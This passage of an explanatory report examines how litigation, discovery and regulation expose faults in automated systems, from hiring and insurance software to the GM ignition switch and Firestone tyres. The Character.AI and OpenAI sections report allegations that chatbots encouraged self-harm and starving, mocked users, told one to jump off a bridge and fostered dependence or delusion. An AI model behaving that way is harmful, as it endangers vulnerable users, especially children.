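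In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials had legal advice that the method was unlawful. In Idaho and Houston, the operators had never checked whether their systems were accurate, so they had no damaging test results to disclose.

### Hiring software: the case against Workday

The lawsuit against Workday is an example of this problem with a private company's software. Cen and colleagues describe a dispute in May 2025 over Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares a CV with a job posting. The claimants asked for the data Workday had used to test it for bias. Workday replied that the feature was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The claimants pointed out that the company's own fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer.

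Workday also withheld its internal audits because its lawyers had directed them, and said it no longer had access to the data used in them. The records of who applied, what score they got and whether they advanced were on Workday's servers, but Workday said the records belonged to the employers. When the claimants demanded the records from employers, the employers referred the claimants back to Workday.

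Those records are the evidence most likely to settle the question. Suppose software lets through 20 per cent of younger applicants and 16 per cent of older ones. A study would need about 1,440 applicants from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Nobody could detect it from one person's 100 rejections or from a description of how the software works.

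The case has nevertheless grown. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age-discrimination claim. In June 2026 the judge ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)), and that its headquarters in the state were a sufficient basis for them (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). By September the claimants were seeking class-action status for other groups too (BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)).

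On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse that request and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. It says that the features at issue came from two different companies and that each employer chose whether to switch them on. It also says that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery do not include it (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). Workday is thus using gaps in the evidence that claimants received to argue against them. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027 and has not decided whether the software discriminates.

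Workday argues that people report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Such reports cannot be used to detect a difference, because the people who joined the case are mostly those who were turned down. A better test would use full applicant records. If the software disadvantages older people, the gap between older and younger applicants' success should be wider at the 112 employers than at the others, after accounting for the kinds of job.

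### Insurers and tenant screening

UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, faces a class action over nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. Families who sued in November 2023 say UnitedHealth used the predictions to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. They allege that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length and dismissed employees who did not. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and that doctors decide.

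The claim survived because the insurance contract promised that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. The families therefore need to show who made them, and the most useful number would be how often staff overrode the prediction. In September 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of discovery to the few patients named in the suit. The families won access to documents on how the company designed and used nH Predict, but not to its data, rules or source code.

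Cen and colleagues repeat a widely reported error rate of about 90 per cent for nH Predict, which no court has confirmed. The complaint also alleges that only 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal against a refusal, so a rate calculated from successful appeals would describe a tiny group with unusually strong reasons to object. Having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals would give a much better estimate.

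In the case brought by Huskey and Wynn, State Farm also says that employees make the decisions. The judge split discovery into phases and limited the first to identifying the tools. That phase produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that State Farm used nearly two dozen automated tools to route claims and look for fraud. The company's lawyers blocked questions about how the tools worked, saying they were outside that phase's scope. State Farm then argued that this limited record already proved that no class action was possible. In June 2025 the court rejected the argument and ordered the second phase, in which the claimants want each tool's inputs and outputs for individual claims. Nobody has yet established whether State Farm tested the tools for racial bias.

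Suits over tenant screening have gone further, with opposite results. SafeRent, whose scores help landlords choose tenants, settled *Louis v. SafeRent* in 2024 for $2.275 million and changed its algorithm. According to Stewart, discovery revealed that the software penalised any eviction record, even if the landlord had evicted the tenant in retaliation, and that this put Black applicants at a disadvantage. Because the case settled, no court tested that account at trial.

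A similar company, CoreLogic, defended its case through trial and appeal. Its CrimSAFE software flagged Mikhail Arroyo, a disabled man in Connecticut, over a minor shoplifting charge that had already been dropped. Leasing staff could see that a record existed but not what it was. His mother and a housing group sued in 2018. After a ten-day trial, the court rejected the housing-discrimination claims. In 2026 an appeal court upheld that result and removed the one small award Arroyo had won under a different law.

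CoreLogic had recorded race only for applicants whom the software matched to a criminal record. The claimants therefore could not calculate whether the software flagged Black applicants more often, and a disclosure order could not have helped because the company had never collected the missing data. The courts decided that CoreLogic was not legally responsible, but they did not find that its flag was a sensible reason to refuse Arroyo. Counting every lost lawsuit as a false alarm would therefore make lawsuits look less reliable than they are.

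The table gives the four dates for each case as far as they are known.

| Case | System in use | First suit | Official confirmation | Stopped or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho care budgets | By 2012 | 2012 | March 2016, court ruling | Redesign ordered March 2016 |
| Houston teacher scores | By 2017 | By 2017 | 2017, ruling that teachers could not check scores | October 2017, settlement |
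| Michigan fraud software | October 2013 | 2015 | After August 2015, state audit | Human review from August 2015; settlement 2017 |
| Workday | By 2023 | 2023 | None | No order |
| UnitedHealth | By 2023 | November 2023 | None | No order |
| State Farm | By 2022 | 2022 | None | No order |
| SafeRent | By 2024 | By 2024 | None; settled | 2024, algorithm changed |
| CoreLogic | By 2018 | 2018 | None; claims failed | No order |

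### The EU's new product liability rules

European claimants usually have no equivalent of American discovery, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive will give them a limited version for some kinds of harm. The directive makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have to turn it into national law by 9 December 2026.

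Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. This would help most claimants' lawyers, though it would have helped the expert in Houston less than the complete data.

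The directive also requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

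This weakens the circular problem, because a company that withholds its records risks losing the case. But it only has to disclose evidence it has. A manufacturer that never tested its software for a particular fault can honestly answer that it has no results, as Idaho did, unless another law required the tests.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination, a refused loan or a lost job, so it would not have helped Mobley against Workday or a tenant challenging an unfair score. A patient whose health worsened after software shortened their care might have a claim, but would still have to connect the injury to a defect in the software. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so claims about older software will remain under the 1985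 directive, which contains no duty to disclose evidence.

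## Suing over a harmful product: cars, chatbots and social media

The hiring, benefits and insurance suits described above challenge decisions that software made about people. Someone injured by a car or a chatbot can instead sue its maker for selling an unsafe product. Product liability law is well suited to revealing faults because the court has to examine how the company designed the product, what it knew about the danger and whether it could have sold a safer version, and most of that information is in the company's own files.

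### What makes a product defective

American law, which varies between states, recognises three kinds of product defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a mistake in making one item, such as a cracked brake hose. A *design defect* affects every item, because the intended design is unreasonably dangerous. A *failure to warn* means the company did not tell users about a danger it knew about or should have known about. Under *strict liability*, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Many claimants also allege negligence, for example that the company tested too little.

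Courts often judge a design by comparing it with a safer alternative. Suppose a chatbot company could have added a filter that stops conversations about self-harm and offers a helpline. The filter would have cost $2 million a year and prevented five injuries, which a court values at $1 million each. The design looks defective because the company saved $2 million by leaving the filter out and caused $5 million of harm. But if the filter would also have cut off harmless conversations worth $4 million to users, its total cost would be $6 million and the company would have a good defence.

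The claimant cannot make this calculation without knowing how many people the product injured, how well the filter worked in tests and why the company left it out. So a judge who accepts that the design is in dispute has a reason to order the company to hand over test results, user complaints, usage data and internal messages.

Chatbot makers have tried to stop suits early. According to *AI Product Liability* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, defendants often argue that a chatbot's answers are expression, so a claim about them punishes speech. Claimants respond by attacking the design around the answers, such as the safeguards, default settings, marketing and what happens when a user mentions suicide. California has also passed a law, AB 316, that limits a company's ability to escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

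The evidence in a product case comes from different places, and a claimant has only some of it at the start.

| Evidence | Who has it at the start | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The crashed car or the chat transcript | The user or family | What the product did on one occasion |
| Adverts, warnings and interviews | Anyone | What the company told people, and sometimes what it knew |
| Reports from other users | The company, and sometimes a regulator | Whether the fault recurred, and when the company heard of it |
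| Tests and monitoring data | The company | How often the fault occurs |
| Records of design changes | The company and its suppliers | When the fault began, and whether anyone tried to fix it |

### The switch that General Motors changed

A lawsuit over the ignition switch in some General Motors (GM) cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, is the classic example of an injured person's expert finding what a manufacturer's own investigators had missed. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The detent plunger, a small spring-loaded part meant to hold the key in place, was too weak in the early switches.

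GM fixed the part without telling most of its staff. In late 2005, months after bad press and customer complaints, the engineer responsible, Ray DeGiorgio, discussed a stronger spring and plunger with the supplier, Delphi. He approved the new design in April 2006 and it went into production after 26 June, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The new switch kept the old part number, so anyone comparing cars by their parts lists would have thought they all had the same switch.

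GM's investigators made little progress in explaining why airbags failed to open in Cobalt crashes, according to a summary of GM's internal inquiry on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. By 2011, staff knew that there was a pattern and that the switch might be to blame, and GM's outside lawyers had warned that a jury might punish the company for years of inaction. The engineer who had approved the switch then told the investigators that he had never changed it, which delayed them further.

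Mark Hood was an engineer working on a suit over the death of Brooke Melton, a Cobalt driver. He told NSPE, an American engineers' society, that he collected switches from wrecked Cobalts of model years 2005 to 2008 in scrapyards and measured the torque needed to turn each one. He then examined photographs and X-rays, took the switches apart, and found that the plungers in the loose switches differed from those in the stiff ones. When the family's lawyer questioned GM's engineers, they at first denied any change.

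MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM's outside lawyers called the finding a "bombshell" and describes it as GM's first knowledge of the change. Even then, nobody immediately told the company's recall committee about the fatal accidents. GM began recalling cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States.

GM had an internal record of the change from April 2006, so the suit exposed a failure that someone inside the company already knew about. It was new to everyone else at GM, because what DeGiorgio knew had never reached the people looking for the cause.

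Other outsiders had identified the switch much earlier. A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers, and researchers at Indiana University, separately worked out that the Cobalt's switch had moved out of position and disabled the airbags. Their reports were public and GM had copies, but nobody at the company read them until 2013, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. Hood added evidence that GM had changed the part.

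AI companies can make the same kind of silent change much more easily. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 kept the name of the model it replaced. K&L Gates advises companies to keep a record over time of the model version, its instructions, connected tools, information sources and safety settings. A claimant should ask for the same list for the day of the injury, because testing today's product may not show how the one that caused the harm behaved.

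### What the regulator did with its complaints

Drivers had warned NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, long before the Melton suit. The first ignition-switch complaints came in 2003, and some described the problem well, according to the campaign group Center for Auto Safety's notes on a government audit (*Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report*). NHTSA first looked at GM's airbag failures as a possible safety problem in 2007 (Automotive Fleet, *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*). It decided not to investigate, did not record why, and stopped monitoring the issue in 2008 when the employee in charge left (Morgan 2015, *Government investigators blast NHTSA in new safety report*, Reuters).

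The DOT Office of Inspector General's audit, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015), found that NHTSA had given manufacturers and consumers so little guidance on what to report that its own investigative chiefs considered much of the data of little use. It also found that staff did not follow standard statistical practice when they analysed manufacturers' reports, and did not screen consumer complaints thoroughly. According to the Center for Auto Safety's notes, NHTSA set aside 90 per cent of consumer complaints.

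Patterns are very hard to see when staff set aside most complaints. Suppose ten drivers report the same fault and staff closely examine a random tenth of all complaints. There is a 65 per cent chance that they will examine at least one of the ten reports, but only a 26 per cent chance that they will examine two or more, the minimum needed to notice a repetition.

NHTSA also admitted that it had not challenged GM's incomplete answers. The auditors did not examine whether GM had told the agency everything it knew, so we cannot tell from the audit how much of the delay was the regulator's fault. The auditors made 17 recommendations, and the head of NHTSA promised to carry them out by June 2016. NHTSA's quicker response to the complaints about sudden braking in Tesla cars, described earlier, came after that deadline.

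### The first suits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including celebrities, cartoon figures and self-described therapists. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021 and released the app on 16 September 2022. By late 2025 it had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2026).

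Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming what his family describes as an intense emotional relationship with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The judge let the case go ahead, treating the app as a product for strict liability, and also allowed claims against a company accused of supplying the underlying technology. This early ruling addressed only whether the claims were legally possible, not whether the app was defective or had contributed to the death.

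Garcia started with better evidence than the jobseekers who sued Workday, because a chatbot's messages are in writing and a family that can get into the account can often read them without a court order. Character.AI's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says that users can export their data or delete their accounts. Someone who suspects that a chatbot harmed them should export the conversations before deleting the account, because deletion may destroy their best evidence.

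Another family, in Texas, sued in December 2024, and families filed three more complaints in federal courts in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). The families alleged that the app showed children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence.

The company made several changes while the suits were pending, including adding pop-up messages that direct users to mental health services. On 29 October 2025, about a year after Garcia sued and about six weeks after the September complaints, it announced that it would ban open-ended chats for people under 18 starting on 24 November. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) says that the changes came in the wake of the lawsuits, but Democratic senators were also examining the company's safety practices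 in 2025, so the suits may not have been the only cause.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The terms are confidential, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Because of the settlements, no court will decide in those cases whether the design was defective, and the public will not learn from a trial what the company's tests had shown before Setzer died.

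The suits reached state officials, who can pursue a case even after a family settles. Several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 suit and identified possible breaches of consumer and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the family settlements became public. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. Kentucky argues the app is a defective and unreasonably dangerous product because it lacks parental controls, adequate filters and effective age checks.

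Kentucky also has to show that the founders knew of the danger, and the opening part of its complaint does this almost entirely from public sources. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google at first decided not to release because of safety concerns. In a 2023 interview about that decision, Shazeer said that large companies worry about products that "can say anything", and that his plan was to "launch as fast as we can". In another interview he called Character.AI "really an experimental science". Before filing a similar case, it is worth searching podcasts and research papers, because founders often describe risks more frankly there than in court.

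The interviews show that Shazeer understood in general that a chatbot might say harmful things, but not that he knew this app was encouraging children to hurt themselves. Evidence that he knew would have to come from complaints, tests and monitoring data, and Kentucky blacked out many of its specific allegations when it filed its suit.

On 7 October 2026 the state filed an unredacted version, which Horwitz (2026) described for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The filing quotes 2025 conversations in which chatbots allegedly insulted one user's appearance and recommended not eating, and encouraged another user's thoughts of self-injury. It also quotes a user's March 2025 email to the company's help centre, reporting that a chatbot had mocked the user's mental health and told them to jump off a bridge.

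If the allegation is right, the email is the most useful item for judging whether the company already knew. It arrived five months after Garcia sued and seven months before the company announced it would close open-ended chats to minors. But a single email does not show how many others the company received or what its staff did with this one. At the invented rate in the earlier example, where 0.25 per cent of harmed people have a complaint logged, one logged complaint would represent 400 people. The state would need the whole help-centre file for the period, with the company's replies, to replace this guess with evidence.

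The unredacted allegations remain unproved. Horwitz notes that it is unclear how the quoted chats came about, and the filing does not give the age of everyone in them, though some are described as children. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but has said it prioritises users' safety. Google, which licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, says it had no part in developing the products.

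Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and could not. This is weak evidence in the company's favour, because it had added safeguards since 2025 and a few attempts would probably miss a rare fault anyway. If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer in one conversation out of every 1,000, a reporter would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one in 20 conversations, and would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance.

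### When the defendant goes bankrupt

On 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's new filing, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure in which a company can sell its business under court supervision. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Disney had already agreed to bid for some of the assets, so the timing does not show that Kentucky's filing caused the bankruptcy.

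A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, though states can usually continue cases that protect public health and safety. The filing also puts the company's safety measures at risk. Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

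The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects children's privacy, but those conversations are the best record of how the chatbots treated minors, and the announcement does not explain what will happen to them. A claimant or attorney general with a pending case should ask the bankruptcy court to order someone to keep the conversations and the old versions of the models until the lawsuits end.

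### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had made him emotionally dependent, given him information about methods of suicide and lacked adequate safeguards. The same day, OpenAI published a statement saying that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long conversations.

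In its statement, OpenAI conceded a weakness in the product but did not accept responsibility for Raine's death. The company said it had learned of the weakness over time, so the suit exposed a fault that OpenAI already knew about. The public concession came about two years and nine months after ChatGPT's release.

Users had raised a related alarm before the Raines did, in the Reddit posts about "spiritual delusions" described earlier, which date from about the time of Adam Raine's death. On 16 October 2026, roughly 18 months after those posts, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal campaign group, announced suits for two people, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of conversations with ChatGPT led them into psychosis. The suits turned this type of public complaint into formal claims that OpenAI has to answer.

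The group announced a third suit on the same day, over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. According to his family's lawyers, ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations over three months and convinced him that life was suffering. They also say police found no family or emotional cause for his death. Even if so, the lack of another known cause does not show that the chatbot caused it, and the transcripts will be much more informative.

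All three suits should join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 suits were already pending against OpenAI in June 2026. Coordination makes evidence cheaper to get, because one set of documents can serve every claimant. If an expert review of OpenAI's tests cost $3 million, 20 families splitting the bill equally would pay $150,000 each. Coordination also lets lawyers compare what OpenAI knew at the time of each injury, which K&L Gates describes as building evidence of a pattern of conduct.

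States have joined in. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. According to Stan, the state calls ChatGPT dangerous in its 83-page complaint and blames it for suicides and for contributing to mass shootings. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October, accusing the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI", October 2026). OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. No court has decided any of these claims.

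People and companies can also sue over a chatbot that someone else used. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI to recover what it had spent dealing with meritless legal filings that someone had written with ChatGPT's help. At least one of the filings cited a case that does not exist. The person who wrote them had no obvious reason to complain about ChatGPT, so the insurer was better placed to notice the fault.

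The table gives the four dates for the GM case and the two chatbots.

| Case | System in use | First complaint or suit | Official confirmation or concession | Stopped or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM ignition switch | By 2003 | 2003, to the regulator | February 2014, recall | Stronger switch in new cars from mid-2006; older cars recalled from February 2014 |
| Character.AI and minors | 16 September 2022 | October 2024, Garcia's suit | None; five suits settled January 2026 | Open-ended chats closed to under-18s on 24 November 2025 |
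| ChatGPT in long conversations | November 2022 | Spring 2025, users' posts; August 2025, the Raines' suit | August 2025, OpenAI's statement | No court order |

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

A chatbot's part in a suicide is much harder to establish than the part GM's switch played in a crash. The switch left physical evidence, but some people in any large group of chatbot users will die by suicide whatever the product does.

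Suppose an app has 20 million users, as Kentucky says Character.AI did, and that 10 in every 100,000 people like them die by suicide each year. About 2,000 users would then die each year even if the app had no effect. If the app raised the risk by 5 per cent, there would be 100 more deaths, and nobody could tell from a list of 2,100 names which 100 the app had caused. Families could sue over deaths that would have happened anyway, and most of the deaths the app did cause might never lead to a suit.

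Comparing users with non-users would not settle the matter either. Lonely or unhappy people may be more likely to talk to a companion chatbot, so users could have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbot helped them.

A transcript can show whether a chatbot responded to someone in distress in a way that its maker could easily have prevented. That is enough to find a failure, even if a court never decides whether the chatbot caused the person's death. Someone looking for faults should therefore read the conversations quoted in a complaint whether or not the claimant later wins, and check whether the quotes leave out replies in which the chatbot urged the user to get help.

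Companies can get much better evidence about causes from their own data. Character.AI closed open-ended chats to users under 18 on a known date, so it could compare how often they mentioned self-harm before and after, with adult users as a comparison group. The comparison would be imperfect because teenagers who lost the feature might talk about their problems on another app, and Kentucky says children can avoid the restriction by entering a false birth date. An operator introducing a new safeguard could get better evidence by giving it to a random half of users first. Claimants should ask whether the company ever ran such a test and, if not, whether anyone proposed one.

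### Social media

The suits against chatbot companies draw heavily on earlier suits against social media companies. Those companies had long relied on Section 230, which shields them from many claims over users' posts. Claimants avoided this defense by suing over the product's design, such as a lack of protection for children, rather than over particular posts. In 2025, for example, Nevada sued MediaLab AI over a messaging app that allegedly had no safety features to stop predators from contacting minors.

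According to Stan, suits of this kind had produced $375 million in verdicts by June 2026, and courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. A chatbot company has less to gain from Section 230 than a social media company does, because its own product writes the words.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave The Wall Street Journal internal documents that included the company's research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. By the time juries heard claims about social media and young people, some of the internal evidence had been public for more than four years. To that extent, the verdicts awarded damages for harm that insiders had already studied and outsiders had already read about.

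The size of a verdict is a poor guide to how much a case revealed, because damages depend on the number of people harmed, state law and how angry the jury was. An investigator will learn more from the trial exhibits, especially if they are sorted by date. An internal study that predates the first complaint is evidence that the company already knew about the harm, while a gap in the studies may mean that nobody looked for it.

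## Getting a finding out of the case file and to those who can act

Trial exhibits can show what a company knew, but most lawsuits never reach trial. The claimants' findings then usually stay with their lawyers. The regulator may never hear about the fault, and the next victim may have to investigate it from scratch.

### How findings stay secret

A *protective order* restricts what the claimant's lawyers and experts may do with the documents they receive in discovery. Companies usually justify the order by saying the material contains trade secrets, as the makers of DNA software argued in the cases above. Claimants often accept the terms because they get the documents sooner. A lawyer who breaks the order risks punishment for contempt of court.

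*Sealing* hides court filings that the public could otherwise read. In a *confidential settlement*, the company pays and the claimant promises not to disclose the amount, the evidence or both, under a private contract that the judge may never see.

US federal courts rarely seal settlements. *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (2004), a study by the courts' research body, the Federal Judicial Center, covered about 289,000 civil cases and found sealed agreements in less than half of one per cent. The original complaint was still public in 97 per cent of the cases with sealed agreements, so anyone looking for failures can usually read what the claimant alleged. The study could not count settlements that the parties kept out of court files, which are probably far more common than sealed ones.

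A *compulsory arbitration* clause in a contract sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Hearings are closed, there is usually no public file, and many clauses forbid group claims. Colvin (2018) estimated in *The Growing Use of Mandatory Arbitration* that such clauses cover more than half of non-union private-sector workers in the United States, about 60 million people. A clause generally binds only people who accepted it, so a chatbot's registered users may be unable to sue in court, while a man whom police arrested after a wrong face match still can.

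These rules also limit what researchers can count. Freilich points out that US property sales are public records and leases usually are not, so there is good data on foreclosures and poor data on evictions. Federal court records are also easier to obtain than state ones. A researcher who counted AI lawsuits from federal records alone would miss everything in arbitration and the coordinated suits against OpenAI in a California state court.

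### What Firestone's opponents knew

Ford began selling the Explorer, a sport utility vehicle, in 1990 and fitted many with Firestone tyres. The tread could peel off at speed, and the vehicle then often rolled over. The first lawsuits date from 1992, according to CBS News' *Hush Money?* (2000). By 1996 several claimants' lawyers had recognised a pattern that pointed to a widespread defect, but they did not tell NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. Nearly all the known deaths happened after 1996. Ford and Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres on 9 August 2000.

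According to McCallum's *Rearranging Deck Chairs on the Titanic*, the lawyers kept quiet because they distrusted NHTSA and thought their first duty was to win as much as possible for their clients. In the early 1990s the agency had closed several investigations of tyres and sport utility vehicles without finding a defect, and judges had then dismissed numerous lawsuits.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their reasoning. A client has a 70 per cent chance of winning $2 million, so the case is worth $1.4 million. If the lawyer reports the pattern and NHTSA finds a defect, the chance of winning rises to 90 per cent. If NHTSA finds none, it falls to 20 per cent. A lawyer who thinks NHTSA has a 60 per cent chance of finding the defect expects the case to be worth $1.24 million after reporting, so reporting costs the client $160,000. If the lawyer trusted NHTSA more and put that chance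 at 80 per cent, reporting would raise the value to $1.52 million. A regulator with a reputation for competent investigations should therefore receive more reports from claimants' lawyers.

Two legal ethicists whom McCallum quotes thought the lawyers had broken no rule. Geoffrey Hazard said they had a civic responsibility but no legal duty. Stephen Gillers said that ethics rules in nearly every state would have forbidden them to reveal the information without the client's permission if doing so could harm the case. The lawyers were free to ask for that permission.

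The lawyers did share what they knew with one another. About 600 belonged to the Attorneys Information Exchange Group, whose members contribute useful documents from their lawsuits. By the time Congress held hearings, the group had 400,000 pages on the tyres. In early September 2000 one member quickly assembled more than 70 internal Ford and Firestone documents into a chronology. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA who ran the consumer group Public Citizen, delivered it to a Senate committee on 12 September. Much of the evidence had been in one place for months, but NHTSA had no access to it.

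Strategic Safety, a consultancy that had researched the tyre failures, denied that the lawyers' silence had held the regulator back. In a statement carried by Just Auto, it said that NHTSA's public database held 36 complaints about tyre failures on Explorers and Ford's Ranger pickups in June 1999, and that the firm had taken the trend to the national media in 1998. The firm was defending its own conduct, but other evidence supports its account. The insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 claims in July 1998, and under NHTSA's written procedures, analysts were to ask outsiders for information only "in rare cases". The agency had enough information to start asking questions, although it could not have known how large the problem was.

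By February 2000, Firestone had received 193 injury claims and 2,288 property damage claims over its tyres, and was defending 66 lawsuits. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had received 46 complaints in almost ten years. Firestone could have told NHTSA about its claims, but NHTSA concluded that the company had broken no reporting duty. The law required a report only once a manufacturer had decided that its product had a safety defect, and Firestone blamed customers for underinflating or overloading the tyres. Ford had replaced tyres on Explorers in several other countries, and the law did not require it to report that either.

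A Houston television report in February 2000 ended the impasse. Viewers began complaining to NHTSA, which had 90 complaints when it opened a formal investigation on 2 May and 750 by mid-August. Bill Touchton, a Florida minister, died on 3 July, five weeks before the recall, when the tread came off a Firestone tyre on a friend's Explorer. NHTSA had counted 192 reported deaths and over 500 injuries as of September 2001, while press reports that October gave 271 deaths.

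### The TREAD Act

Congress responded within weeks of the recall with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act of 2000, under which reporting no longer depended on the manufacturer's own judgement. Under NHTSA's rules, which took effect in 2003, larger manufacturers must report every claim or notice alleging that a defect in their product caused a death or injury, whether or not they agree. They must also send quarterly totals of complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and staff reports from the field, sorted by vehicle component. Separate rules cover foreign recalls of similar vehicles.

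The rubber industry estimated that the rules would cost more than $100 million. NHTSA expected them to cost $70 million to set up and $1.72 million a year to run, and to save $9 million a year, mainly through earlier and therefore cheaper recalls. On NHTSA's figures, the rules would pay for themselves in about ten years, before counting any lives saved.

Claimants' lawyers have no duty to report under the Act. McCallum wanted Congress to add one because manufacturers like Firestone had shown that they would not volunteer the information. But such a duty could put lawyers in conflict with their own clients, and manufacturers already have to report the same lawsuits. A lighter rule could require claimants' lawyers to tell NHTSA only that a suit exists, so that the agency could check manufacturers' reports.

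### How well the reports have worked

At the time of the 2015 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, NHTSA had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records. Its head of defect investigations told the auditors that the agency relied on an "honor system". One carmaker left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports to the agency. NHTSA staff had asked the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles failed to report required data for about ten years after NHTSA first noticed the problem.

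Manufacturers also had wide discretion over labels. They had to sort faults in vehicles with more than 15,000 parts into 24 categories. Staff said some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" by writing phrases such as "strange odor", which could leave fire-related incidents out of the totals.

The General Motors ignition-switch case shows that complete reports would not have been enough. GM sent NHTSA about 2,000 death and injury reports on the cars it later recalled. The supporting papers for one of them included the Wisconsin trooper's report on the switch, but the two NHTSA employees who reviewed those papers in 2007 missed the connection between the switch and the airbag failures.

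Investigations have been slow too. In a sample from 2018 and 2019, 26 of 27 missed the agency's own time targets, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

The best guide for designing a similar law is a review that Congress ordered, NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023). It found that individual death and injury claims and copies of field reports were among the most useful data. Bulk totals of consumer complaints were among the least useful and were expensive to produce. The agency therefore proposed collecting more records of single incidents, which it can still add up when it wants totals. It also proposed clearer rules for reporting software updates that manufacturers send to cars remotely.

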